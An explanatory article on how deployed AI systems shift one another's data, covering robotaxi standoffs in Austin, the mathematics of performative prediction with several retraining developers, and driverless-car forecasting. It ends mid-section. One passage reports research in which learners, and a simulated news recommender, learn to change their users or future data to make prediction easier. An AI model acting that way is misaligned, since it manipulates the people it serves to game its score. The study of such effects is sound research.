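# How deployed AI systems change the data that other AI systems meet

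## What it means for one AI system to shift another's data

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed three driverless taxis from different companies (a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab) stuck facing one another on a narrow street. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) attributes such problems to the companies having trained their cars to handle erratic human drivers, when the cars now meet other robotaxis that are erratic in a different way.

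A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples. Its developer collects data, such as hours of driving or years of share prices, fits a model to it, and deploys the model on the assumption that new cases will resemble the old ones. That assumption can fail for many reasons, including that someone else has deployed another system in the same place.

The Austin video is an anecdote, and it does not establish why the cars got stuck. 快科技's Chinese-language news item *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) gives the account of the person filming, who said the Waymo kept inching forward while the Cybercab backed up and came forward again several times without clearing the way. Human drivers get stuck on such streets too, but these meetings between driverless cars are new. According to the same item, Waymo has carried paying passengers in Austin since March 2025, Zoox arrived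 in March 2026, and Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public only on 4 September 2026, about seven weeks before the video. By late October, Tesla had more than 1,000 vehicles registered to its robotaxi service in Texas, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*. Driving data recorded the previous spring could include only the Cybercabs, if any, that Tesla was testing at the time.

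### Distribution shift and its two common forms

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer trained a system on and the data the system meets in use. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome to predict. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define the shift as a difference in the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of input and outcome turns up:

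$$P(X, Y \mid \text{training}) \neq P(X, Y \mid \text{use})$$

Suppose a car's software predicts whether an oncoming car on a narrow street will give way (Y) from that car's speed, its distance and the width of the gap (X). The developer gathered the data in quiet suburbs and then sends the car downtown. Tight gaps are common there, but oncoming cars at the same speed, distance and gap width still give way as often as they did in the suburbs. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the relation between input and outcome, stays the same. If oncoming cars start giving way less often at the same speed, distance and gap width, P(Y | X) has changed, which is concept shift.

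A new robotaxi fleet can cause either concept shift or covariate shift, depending on the predictor's inputs. In an invented example, 80% of oncoming human-driven cars that brake 20 metres away then pull aside, but only 30% of a certain robotaxi do. When that robotaxi makes up 1% of the braking cars, the overall rate is 0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 30% = 79.5%. When it makes up 20%, the rate is 70%. A predictor that ignores the make of the oncoming car faces concept shift, because the same input now leads to a different rate of pulling aside. If the make is one of the inputs, the same change is covariate shift, because each kind of car behaves as it did before but one kind has become more common. Adding the make does not solve the problem if the training data contains almost no examples of that robotaxi.

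### Cross-system shift as a counterfactual

Cross-system shift is distribution shift in one system's data caused by deploying or updating another system that it does not control. The name is only a working label, but the idea is at least a decade old. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a Google paper about maintaining live models, described "hidden feedback loops" in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. In its example, two investment companies each run a stock-prediction model, and an improvement or bug in one model changes the buying behaviour of the other.

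The word "caused" calls for a comparison. Let $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ stand for the parameters of two deployed models, the numbers that fix how each behaves, and write $D_i(\theta_i, \theta_j)$ for the distribution of system i's data while both are running. The notation adapts that of Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, who let each developer's data depend on the models of all the developers at once. Put $\varnothing$ in the place of $\theta_j$ for a world in which nobody deployed system j. Then j shifts i's data if

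$$D_i(\theta_i, \theta_j) \neq D_i(\theta_i, \varnothing)$$

and an update of j from $\theta_j$ to $\theta_j'$ shifts them if $D_i(\theta_i, \theta_j') \neq D_i(\theta_i, \theta_j)$. System i stays as it was in both comparisons.

Narang and colleagues measure the size of a shift by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is roughly the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust a model. If that gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance between data points, then a shift of size W changes the average gradient by at most βW. A small shift can therefore only slightly alter what the model would learn from its next batch of data.

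The definition is hard to apply because nobody observes the world without system j, so using it requires assumptions about that world. If Cybercabs left Austin, some of their passengers would ride in Waymos, some would ride in cars with human drivers, and some would stay home. Each of these possibilities gives system i different data, so any claim about the size of a cross-system shift depends on what would have taken j's place.

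A rival can also affect a developer without shifting the distribution of the developer's data. In the model of Narang and colleagues, a developer's loss can also depend directly on other developers' choices. For example, if a competitor undercuts a taxi company, the company loses money even if its cars meet the same street scenes as before.

### Four channels

The most obvious way for one system to shift another's data is for its behaviour to be part of the other's input. This happens between cars on a road, and also within software when one model reads another's output. Sculley and colleagues warned that even improving an upstream model can harm the models that depend on it. Suppose an upstream model has long overstated some risk, and a downstream model has learned to correct for this. If the upstream team quietly fixes the error, the downstream model will keep correcting for it and its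 predictions will be wrong. Sculley and colleagues called downstream users "undeclared consumers" when the upstream team does not know they exist. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes the same path in a business that predicts which customers will leave, where just sending traffic to a different model version can shift the predictions, and the shift then passes to a dependent model that another team often manages.

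One system can also shift another's data by changing how people behave. Applicants tailor their profiles to the admissions rules of several colleges, or to the lending terms of several banks, so when one college changes its rule, the applications that the others receive change too. Narang and colleagues built their theory around cases like these. On a web page where one system picks products and another picks reviews, improving the product picker changes what visitors click on, which changes the review picker's data.

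Other shifts happen through shared records that later become training data. Web text is the largest example, since language models both write it and learn from it. Credit histories are another. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as risky. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, and the burden of that rate causes the default the model predicted. Once the default is in the borrower's credit history, a second bank's model trained on such histories learns from an outcome the first model helped to produce, even before the second model assesses any applicants.

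The last channel is aggregate quantities such as prices and travel times. Narang and colleagues give the example of several mapping apps that forecast travel times and recommend routes. Drivers follow the recommendations, which changes the traffic, and every app then observes the same travel times, which all of the apps have influenced. This can happen without the apps interacting directly or having any information about each other. Aggregates also hide their causes, so the travel time on a slow road doesn't show which app sent the cars there.

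### What the term leaves out

Self-induced shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data, so that $D_i$ changes because $\theta_i$ did. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a learner can benefit from causing it. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting its current audience better, or by changing its audience to one that is easier to predict. Inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, which is covariate shift in the audience, and exposure to a story may raise a reader's interest in similar ones, which is concept shift.

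Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of when a learner will change its future data to make it easier to predict. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so guessing zero for each minimizes its immediate expected error. But whenever its guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number loses all its variance at the next step, making it trivial to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² at the next step, where σ² is the first number's usual variance, so it lowers the total error over time whenever σ² is above 0.25. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which responds only to the present error, almost never learned to guess this way. They often did when the training also included population-based training, a method that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst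 with altered copies of the best.

In a simulated news recommender, the same addition raised accuracy and made users' interests drift faster and further, although the extra drift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. The researchers built the possibility of drift into the simulation and measured how much the training method increased it, so none of this is evidence from deployment.

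As a remedy, they rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner took the loss from the bad guess and the next got the easier data. This removed most of the behaviour in the minimal tests but did not work well in the recommender. Rotation in effect turns self-induced shift into cross-system shift. A learner gains no advantage over its competitors by improving data that another learner will meet, and by the same reasoning it is not disadvantaged by spoiling that data. In economic terms this is an externality, and it suggests that ordinary training will not correct cross-system shift by itself.

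The two kinds can also occur together. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes how people, institutions and algorithms observe a deployed policy and adapt to it. If Waymo made its cars more assertive, and Tesla released a system retrained on the resulting traffic, Tesla's release would shift Waymo's data, and Waymo's own release would be an indirect cause.

Exogenous drift is change in the data that no deployed model caused. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used in snow; Fybish and Susnjak mention an ageing population in medicine. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) stresses that in practice a model influences its future data while the world also changes for other reasons. A comparison of Austin traffic before and after 4 September 2026 would reflect the effects of the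 Cybercabs, but also those of the autumn weather and any new roadworks, and observing the change in the data would not be enough to separate them.

A deliberate attack can work through the same channels, and may look the same from system i's side. An attacker chooses $\theta_j$ to make system i's loss large, whereas an ordinary competitor chooses $\theta_j$ to make its own loss small and shifts $D_i$ as a by-product. This matters for defence because an attacker looks for the worst case and adapts to each fix, while a by-product shift has no particular tendency to be the worst case.

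Systems can also fail alike because they share a design, without either shifting the other's data. Two taxis with the same software may both misread a snow-covered sign, but each would misread it even if the other were off the road. Shared design can still contribute to a shift. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, point out that trading agents with similar strategies and correlated signals may all sell at once. Their combined selling then moves the price that each of them reads. The report adds that the problem could grow if a few leading models underlie a vast number of seemingly different agents.

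### Two hard cases

Suppose a taxi company installs new software in half its cars and leaves the old software in the rest. The old version now meets cars that were absent from its training data, so $D_{old}(\theta_{old}, \theta_{new})$ differs from $D_{old}(\theta_{old}, \varnothing)$, just as it would if the new cars belonged to a rival. The notation is the same in both cases, but here the company controls both versions. It picks the release date and can run them against each other beforehand, so with the company as the unit, this is self-induced shift. That label fits less well when control is weak. A team whose model depends on another team's unannounced updates is in much the same position as an outsider.

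Cars in the same fleet can block one another. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* describes a video of three Waymos stuck on a dead-end street, two of them so close that their front fenders appear to touch. Three cars running identical software could get stuck this way, so the jam is weak evidence of a conflict between software generations.

A rival might take a developer's published model, fine-tune it (train it further on data of the rival's choosing) and deploy the result. The original developer supplied most of what is in $\theta_j$ but has no say over the extra training or the release, so this is cross-system shift despite the common ancestry. One might hope that common ancestry makes the shift milder, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may be able to reason about one another more easily.

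An experiment in the same report gives a reason for doubt. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on a US rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. Another model described traffic scenes to both, and the researchers tested whether their choices cleared a path. Models without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The researchers chose rules that conflict and used no real vehicles, so the result does not measure how often deployed systems conflict. But it does show that fine-tuning can be enough to make two copies of the same model incompatible.

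### Why partly conflicting interests make matters worse

Hammond and colleagues state that the actions and adaptations of other agents are a key source of distributional shift, and that work on single agents often ignores them or, at best, treats them as outside drift. Other agents can behave in so many ways that no training dataset is likely to cover them all.

How much trouble this causes depends on the parties' interests. In a two-player game with completely opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a developer can in principle prepare without knowing the opponent. There is no such guarantee when interests coincide, because many good solutions are incompatible with one another, such as driving on the left and driving on the right. But communication helps a great deal in that case, because one agent can announce what it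 will do and neither side has a reason to lie or deviate.

Hammond and colleagues expect more trouble where interests overlap only in part. The Austin street is a small example. All three companies want the jam to end, but each would presumably prefer that another company's car reverse. 快科技 blames the lack of any means for the companies' cars to negotiate right of way. A common radio protocol would let a car signal that it will back up, or that it will not. Agreement would still depend on what each side believes the other will accept, and a record of human drivers is a poor guide to what a rival's software will accept.

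The report gives the example of a negotiating agent trained with counterparts that all bargained in similar ways. Such an agent can be catastrophically overconfident in a high-stakes negotiation, where its training data may offer little precedent anyway. The agents and their designers also have an incentive to keep adapting to one another, so a counterpart that was familiar last year may no longer be. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that research on such dynamics has so far dealt mainly with small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms, so their expectation rests more on argument than on observed deployments.

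## The mathematics of several models retraining on shared data

Retraining can go wrong even for a developer with no competitors, because of self-induced shift, the change that a model's own deployment causes in the data it later meets. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the study of prediction under such shift its name and the form that most later work uses.

Let θ be the model's parameters, ℓ(z; θ) its loss on a data point z, and D(θ) the distribution of the data once the developer has deployed it. The loss that the developer should expect in use is the performative risk:

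$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here θ appears twice, as the model under evaluation and as a cause of the data. Ordinary retraining ignores the second role. The developer collects data under the current model $\theta_t$, treats them as fixed, and finds the model that fits them best:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

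A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model.

### When retraining settles down

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three constants. The sensitivity γ is the furthest that the data can move, in Wasserstein-1 distance, when the parameters move by one unit. As before, β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data move. The curvature α is the least rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move, so a large α means a steep-sided bowl with a well-defined bottom. (These letters follow Narang and colleagues; Perdomo and colleagues write ε for the sensitivity and γ for the curvature.)

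Suppose two candidate models are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most γd, so the gradients differ by at most βγd. In a bowl with curvature α, a change of that size in the gradient moves the bottom by at most βγd/α. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most

$$\rho = \frac{\beta\gamma}{\alpha}$$

If ρ is below 1, distances shrink every round and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. At ρ = 0.8, the distance to that model falls to 1% of its original size within 21 rounds, but at ρ = 0.99 this can take 459 rounds.

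Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to settle if any of the assumptions is violated. In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. The retrained model's prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. In another example, the loss has no curvature, and the model jumps between the two ends of its range however weakly the data depend on the model.

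Retraining may converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when the data respond weakly and the loss is well behaved, a stable model must lie close to the one with the lowest performative risk. But the response must be weaker than ρ < 1 requires. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

For example, suppose a firm chooses an advertising level θ, pays ½θ² for it, and earns θz, where z is demand. Demand averages 0.8θ, but the firm doesn't know that advertising causes it. If the firm takes last month's demand as given, its best choice is θ = z, so each month it advertises about 80% as much as the month before. Here ρ is 0.8, so the convergence theorem applies, and advertising converges to zero. But the firm's average profit is actually 0.8θ² − ½θ² = 0.3θ², which is lowest at zero.

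### Several developers at once

With n developers, write θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ) for the list of deployed models. Narang and colleagues define a performatively stable equilibrium as a list θ* in which each model is already the best fit to the data that all of them together produce. When each developer's loss depends directly only on its own model, this means

$$\theta_i^* \in \arg\min_{\theta_i}\, \mathbb{E}_{z_i \sim D_i(\theta^*)}\, \ell_i(\theta_i; z_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

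They proved that if all the developers retrain in step, each on the data from the previous round, the models converge to a unique stable equilibrium whenever

$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\beta_i \gamma_i}{\alpha}\right)^2} < 1$$

The constants mean almost the same as before. β_i is specific to developer i's loss, and α is a curvature that holds for the whole group. The important change is that γ_i now measures how far developer i's data move when the whole list of models moves by one unit. A developer whose own model barely affects its data can still have a large γ_i because its competitors' models move those data.

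The condition also gets harder to meet as the group grows. If every developer has the same ratio r = β_iγ_i/α, then ρ = r√n, so r must be below 0.5 for four developers and below 0.1 for a hundred.

### Two firms that each predict a mean

Suppose two firms each predict an average, and each firm's data respond to both predictions. Firm i's data have mean

$$1 + a\theta_i + b\theta_j$$

where a is the effect of its own prediction and b is the effect of its rival's. Both firms start at 0 and repeatedly set their prediction to the mean of their latest data. Let a = 0.3. With b = 0.5, the first refit gives 1, the second gives 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and the third gives 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.44.

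| Refits | Prediction when b = 0.5 | Prediction when b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 3.31 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 6.11 |
| 20 | 4.94 | 57.3 |
| Limit | 5 | none |

As long as the two firms' predictions are equal, each refit replaces their common value θ with 1 + (a + b)θ. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.8, and the predictions settle where θ = 1 + 0.8θ, at 5. With b = 0.8, the multiplier is 1.1, and they grow without limit. If either firm were alone, its prediction would settle where θ = 1 + 0.3θ, at about 1.43. A firm that tested its model without the rival present would therefore see quick convergence and no sign that the predictions could grow without limit.

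With the loss ½(z − θ)², α and β are both 1 and each γ_i is √(a² + b²), so ρ = √(2(a² + b²)). This is about 0.82 for b = 0.5 and 1.21 for b = 0.8, so the theorem guarantees convergence only in the first case. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, ρ is 1.13, but the predictions still converge to 5.

The predictions still keep growing if the firms take turns, each retraining until it settles while the other keeps its model fixed. Firm 1 settles at (1 + 0.8θ₂)/0.7, so each one-unit increase in firm 2's prediction raises firm 1's by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14 units. If both start at 0, firm 1 moves to 1.43, then firm 2 to 3.06, then firm 1 to 4.93, and the predictions continue to rise.

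When b = 0.8, a stable equilibrium exists with both firms predicting −10, but retraining moves them away from it. Real predictions often have limits, which change how this failure appears. If neither firm can predict more than 100, both firms' predictions rise to 100 and stay there while their data average 111. A firm that checked only whether its model had stopped changing would not notice that its predictions were too low.

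### Overshooting, and adding more firms

Smaller updates slow this runaway but do not stop it. If each firm goes only halfway to its new fit, the distance from −10 grows by 5% a round instead of 10%. Smaller updates can stop a runaway when predictions push outcomes the other way, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers elsewhere. If the mean is 1 − 1.5θ, full refits overshoot by more each time, but half-steps converge quickly.

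Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied this second kind of feedback, with several learners predicting the same outcome. Each learner has an influence λ_i, which might stand for the capital of a hedge fund. For any given influences, the learners converge if they learn slowly enough. But for any fixed learning speeds, however slow, there are settings in which a large enough total influence produces chaos in the formal sense. This means there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close together and separating again. Every new learner adds to the total influence, so adding enough of them can make a stable system chaotic.

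Adding firms can also make the mean-prediction example unstable. With n firms that each affect every other by b, the multiplier is a + (n − 1)b. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, four firms have a multiplier of 0.9, and their predictions settle at 10. A fifth firm raises the multiplier to 1.1, and all five predictions grow without limit, even though the original four firms haven't changed how they train.

Searching more cleverly for a stable model does not work in general either. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a single stable model to good precision is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, a problem with no known efficient method. This holds even for one learner with a squared loss and data that respond linearly. The mean-prediction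 example is easy because it reduces to two equations, while the hard cases have many parameters, each confined to a range. These are worst cases, and a particular market might be much easier.

### Nash equilibrium

At a stable equilibrium, no developer can do better on the data as they stand. At a Nash equilibrium, no developer can do better by changing its own model, even after counting how the change would move its data. Narang and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting the gradient of developer i's true loss into two parts:

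$$\nabla_i L_i = P_i + Q_i$$

P_i is the effect of changing the model with the data held fixed, and Q_i is the effect the change has through the data. Leaving aside solutions at the edge of the allowed range, every P_i is zero at a stable equilibrium, while every sum P_i + Q_i is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

The two coincide in the mean-prediction example because a firm whose prediction already equals the mean of its data gains nothing by moving that mean. They differ when firms set prices. Suppose two taxi firms each choose a price x_i, measured from some base level, and firm i's demand is 10 − x_i + 0.5x_j. Each firm's payoff is price times demand, minus a penalty of x_i² for extreme prices, similar to one that Narang and colleagues use.

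A firm that retrains takes current demand as given, so it ignores the riders it would lose by charging more and raises its price until the penalty outweighs the gain. The stable price is 4, which gives each firm a payoff of 16. At the Nash equilibrium, the firms account for those lost riders, so they charge about 2.86 and get about 16.3 each. If they set prices jointly, they would charge 3.33 and get 16.7 each.

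Narang and colleagues found the same ordering when they simulated competition between Uber and Lyft in Boston. The firms' combined score (revenue minus a small penalty) was about 83% of the best joint score at the stable equilibrium and 90% at the Nash equilibrium. But a firm that accounts for its effect on demand does not always benefit when its rival does the same. When one simulated firm ignored all such effects, the other earned more than it would have at the Nash equilibrium.

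Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder. Narang and colleagues guarantee a unique one, which standard gradient methods can find, if ρ is below ½ and the Q terms satisfy a second condition, monotonicity. Roughly, this means that as the developers move together in some direction, their incentives to shift their data don't push them further that way. In the mean-prediction example, monotonicity requires b to be no larger than a, so that a rival affects a firm's data no more than the firm itself does. When a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, neither condition holds but there is still a Nash equilibrium at 5, so the conditions are again sufficient but not necessary.

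The developer also needs to know Q_i, which ordinary training data do not reveal. Two methods address this by perturbing the deployed model at random, so both require the developer to experiment on its own customers. The first measures only the resulting loss, and may need about 100 times as many rounds to cut the squared error tenfold. If the data respond linearly to the deployed model, the developer can instead use the perturbations to estimate that response, and then about ten times as many rounds are enough.

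### Weaker assumptions about how the data respond

The constants β and γ are hard to measure, because a developer rarely knows how its data would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, replace the product β_iγ_i with a single quantity, $\hat\varepsilon_i$. This is the largest change in developer i's average gradient per unit of change in everyone's models, and developers can estimate it from the rounds they have already run. Retraining converges if

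$$\alpha > \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat\varepsilon_i^{\,2}}$$

With finite samples, their guarantee needs α to be more than twice the right-hand side.

Developers can't choose how their data respond, but they can raise the curvature α by adding a penalty on large parameters to each loss. Zhong and colleagues' algorithm does this, increasing the penalty whenever the estimated sensitivity rises. The models then settle, but not necessarily where they fit the data. In the two-firm example with b = 0.8, the firms would estimate a combined sensitivity of 1.1 as they moved in step. With the paper's safety factor of 2.1, they would raise α to 2.31 and each settle at 1/(2.31 − 1.1), or about 0.83, while their data averaged 1.91. Each firm's penalty also depends on every firm's sensitivity, so rivals would have to share their estimates.

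The algorithm still did well in simulation. In a second model of the Boston taxi market, with demand at its most sensitive to price, it earned a total of about $215,000, compared with about $158,000 for the best competing method and about $50,000 for ordinary retraining. The word "arbitrary" in the paper's title is too strong, however. If the data change abruptly when a model crosses some threshold, a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the gradient, and no finite $\hat\varepsilon_i$ is large enough to cover this.

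Other work relaxes the assumptions for a single learner. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data respond to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks, since two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems.

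Retraining on old data as well as new can make a model's predictions much steadier. In the threshold example of Perdomo and colleagues, a model that starts at 0 and retrains on its whole history predicts 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½ instead of jumping between 0 and 1. The sequence has a kind of stability even though no single prediction is stable.

### Learners with vanishing regret

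Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, turned this idea into a general theorem. It relies on regret, which is the difference between the total loss of the models that a learner used over T rounds and the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta)$$

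A learner has vanishing regret, or "no regret", if Regret_T/T goes to zero as T grows, whatever data it meets. Several common methods qualify when losses are bounded, including gradient descent with shrinking steps on a convex loss. Retraining on the whole history also qualifies if the loss is strongly convex.

Farina and Perdomo call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have a lower average loss than the mixture on the data that the mixture produces. They proved that the mixture giving equal weight to each model a learner has used falls short of stability by at most Regret_T/T, on average over the random data. With several developers, the shortfall is at most the largest Regret_T/T among them. The result holds for any number of developers, however strongly the data respond to their models.

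In the proof, the loss on the observed data in each round differs from its expected value only by sampling noise, which averages zero given everything that came before. The remaining term is the regret. No-regret methods keep it small even against an opponent who picks the data after seeing the model, and a population that reacts to the model is no worse than such an opponent.

The theorem avoids both the missing stable model in the threshold example and the hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues by guaranteeing less. In the example of the two firms with b = 0.8, suppose predictions are capped at 100 so that losses are bounded. If both firms retrain on their whole history, then, ignoring noise, they predict about 6.7 after 100 refits and 11 after 1,000. Without the cap, retraining only on the latest data would have taken them to about 138,000 after 100. Over the 1,000 rounds, each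 firm's average squared error is about 3.7, and the best fixed prediction would have lowered it by only about 0.02, so average regret is close to zero. Yet the predictions are still rising and still trail the data by about 2. Farina and Perdomo write that their result helps explain why common methods prevent runaway feedback loops. In this example, retraining on the whole history makes the runaway very slow, but the predictions keep rising until they reach the cap.

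### What a mixture means for a firm that deploys one model

A firm could use a mixture in practice by drawing one of its past models at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo describe a school department that does this to predict which students will drop out. Each student responds to the one prediction made about them, and the guarantee holds on average across students.

Drawing a model once and keeping it does not work. In the threshold example, a firm that drew ½ and kept it would see only zeros and want to retrain. Averaging the parameters of the firm's old models does not work in general either, because the average is a new model that produces its own data. Averaging is safe under stricter conditions, such as ρ < 1 for a single learner.

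Competing firms have a further problem, because the multiplayer guarantee covers only combinations of models that were live at the same time. If firm 1 draws its model from round 37 and firm 2 draws from round 512, the two models may never have been live together, and the theorem does not cover the data they would produce. To reproduce the mixture, the firms would need to draw the same round number, which rivals have little reason to arrange.

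The theorem more naturally describes the past. If a firm deploys one model at a time and keeps updating it by a no-regret method, it can conclude that no fixed model would have done much better over the whole period on the data that arrived. The firm still cannot tell from this whether its current model is stable, or whether a different model would have brought it better data.

### Which assumptions fail in practice

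The convergence theorems assume that deploying the same models twice produces the same data. This assumption fails when the data change for reasons unrelated to the models, or when they depend on earlier models, as when listeners' tastes reflect years of past recommendations. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to data that depend on the whole history of models, but it still covers only the average over time.

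Smooth responses are also doubtful wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

Most of these theorems also require a loss with enough curvature. The loss of a neural network generally isn't even convex, so they don't apply to language models that train on one another's text. Even the squared loss in ordinary regression lacks the required curvature at individual data points unless the developer adds a penalty, although Farina and Perdomo have a method for that case.

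The multiplayer theorems also assume a fixed set of developers, and the ones on repeated retraining assume that all developers update at the same time. In practice, companies enter and leave markets, and they retrain on their own schedules, partly because of cost. The guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues for retraining on finite samples also requires about 1,000 times as much data to halve the remaining distance when the data have ten dimensions. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee requires far less data, but it applies only to the mixture.

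None of the experiments measured how one deployed model changed another's data. Perdomo and colleagues started from real credit records, but used a formula for how applicants would alter their profiles. Zhong and colleagues used 2021 figures for 28 oil-exporting countries, but wrote their own equation for how the price would respond. Both Boston simulations began with the same public dataset of Uber and Lyft rides. Narang and colleagues assumed that demand would fall linearly with price, with a 50% price rise cutting demand by 75%, while Zhong and colleagues assumed an S-shaped curve. The Wisconsin jump was observed in the field, but it concerns students' response to a single predictive model.

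## Driverless cars on roads shared with other driverless cars

A driverless car must predict what the vehicles around it will do next, and developers have built the models that do this mostly from recordings of human drivers. Such a model takes a map and the recent movements of nearby road users, and outputs several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each path. A typical training example in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of driving logs used in much of the research below, contains one second of past motion and the eight seconds that followed.

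The planner then chooses the car's own path in light of those forecasts. One common way to train a planner is behaviour cloning, which fits it to what expert drivers did in recorded situations. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of the field, write the quantity to minimize as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

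Here s_i is a recorded situation, a_i is what the driver did, π_θ(s_i) is what the planner would do, and ℓ is the penalty for any difference. A planner can learn from such logs how to respond to a hesitant human, but not how to respond to another company's robotaxi that hesitates in a way no human does.

Developers also test driverless cars in simulated traffic. According to the survey, the mainstream simulators still mostly replay recorded traffic or move the background cars by simple rules, such as a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. A replayed car cannot take part in a standoff, because it drives its recorded path no matter what the tested car does. Newer simulators use learned models of drivers, but a leading benchmark scores these by how well they match logged traffic. An accurate simulation of a street full of robotaxis would score badly against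 a log that contained few of them. The survey also reports that most methods either model every vehicle as human-like or focus only on the tested car's planning. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla may have better internal simulators, built with newer data than researchers have.

Driverless cars can make these records out of date because human drivers may change how they drive around the cars, and because the cars may meet one another.

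### A car that always yields

Millard-Ball (2018) analysed encounters between pedestrians and autonomous vehicles as a game. According to the summary in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026), if a car always yields, taking the gap becomes the best choice for the road users around it, whatever else happens. The model predicts that road users will widely exploit such cars once they are common.

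Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a driver who wants to cut in gains 1 if the other car makes room, gets 0 for waiting, and loses 100 if the other car holds its position and the two collide. If the other car holds its position with probability q, cutting in is worth on average

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 - 100q = 1 - 101q$$

Cutting in beats waiting only if q, the probability that the other car holds its position, is below about 1%. A human driver who is distracted or stubborn one time in fifty is above that threshold, so waiting is better. If the other car never holds its position, q is zero and cutting in is always better.

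The argument depends on drivers knowing that q is close to zero and facing no other penalty for cutting in, such as a fine. If it is right, the effect should grow as drivers gain experience with the cars, so a study done early in a deployment could miss most of it. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should want driverless cars to be slightly unpredictable, to discourage drivers from exploiting them. In the example, holding position 2% of the time would be enough, but it works by creating a risk of collision, so a car that does this will sometimes collide.

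### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Alhuraish and colleagues looked for the effect in 25,906 scenarios from the Waymo dataset. A Waymo's sensors record drivers who cut in front of it or in front of other cars nearby, so both kinds of event come from the same roads. A detector with eight conditions on position, speed and timing found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars within 75 metres of it.

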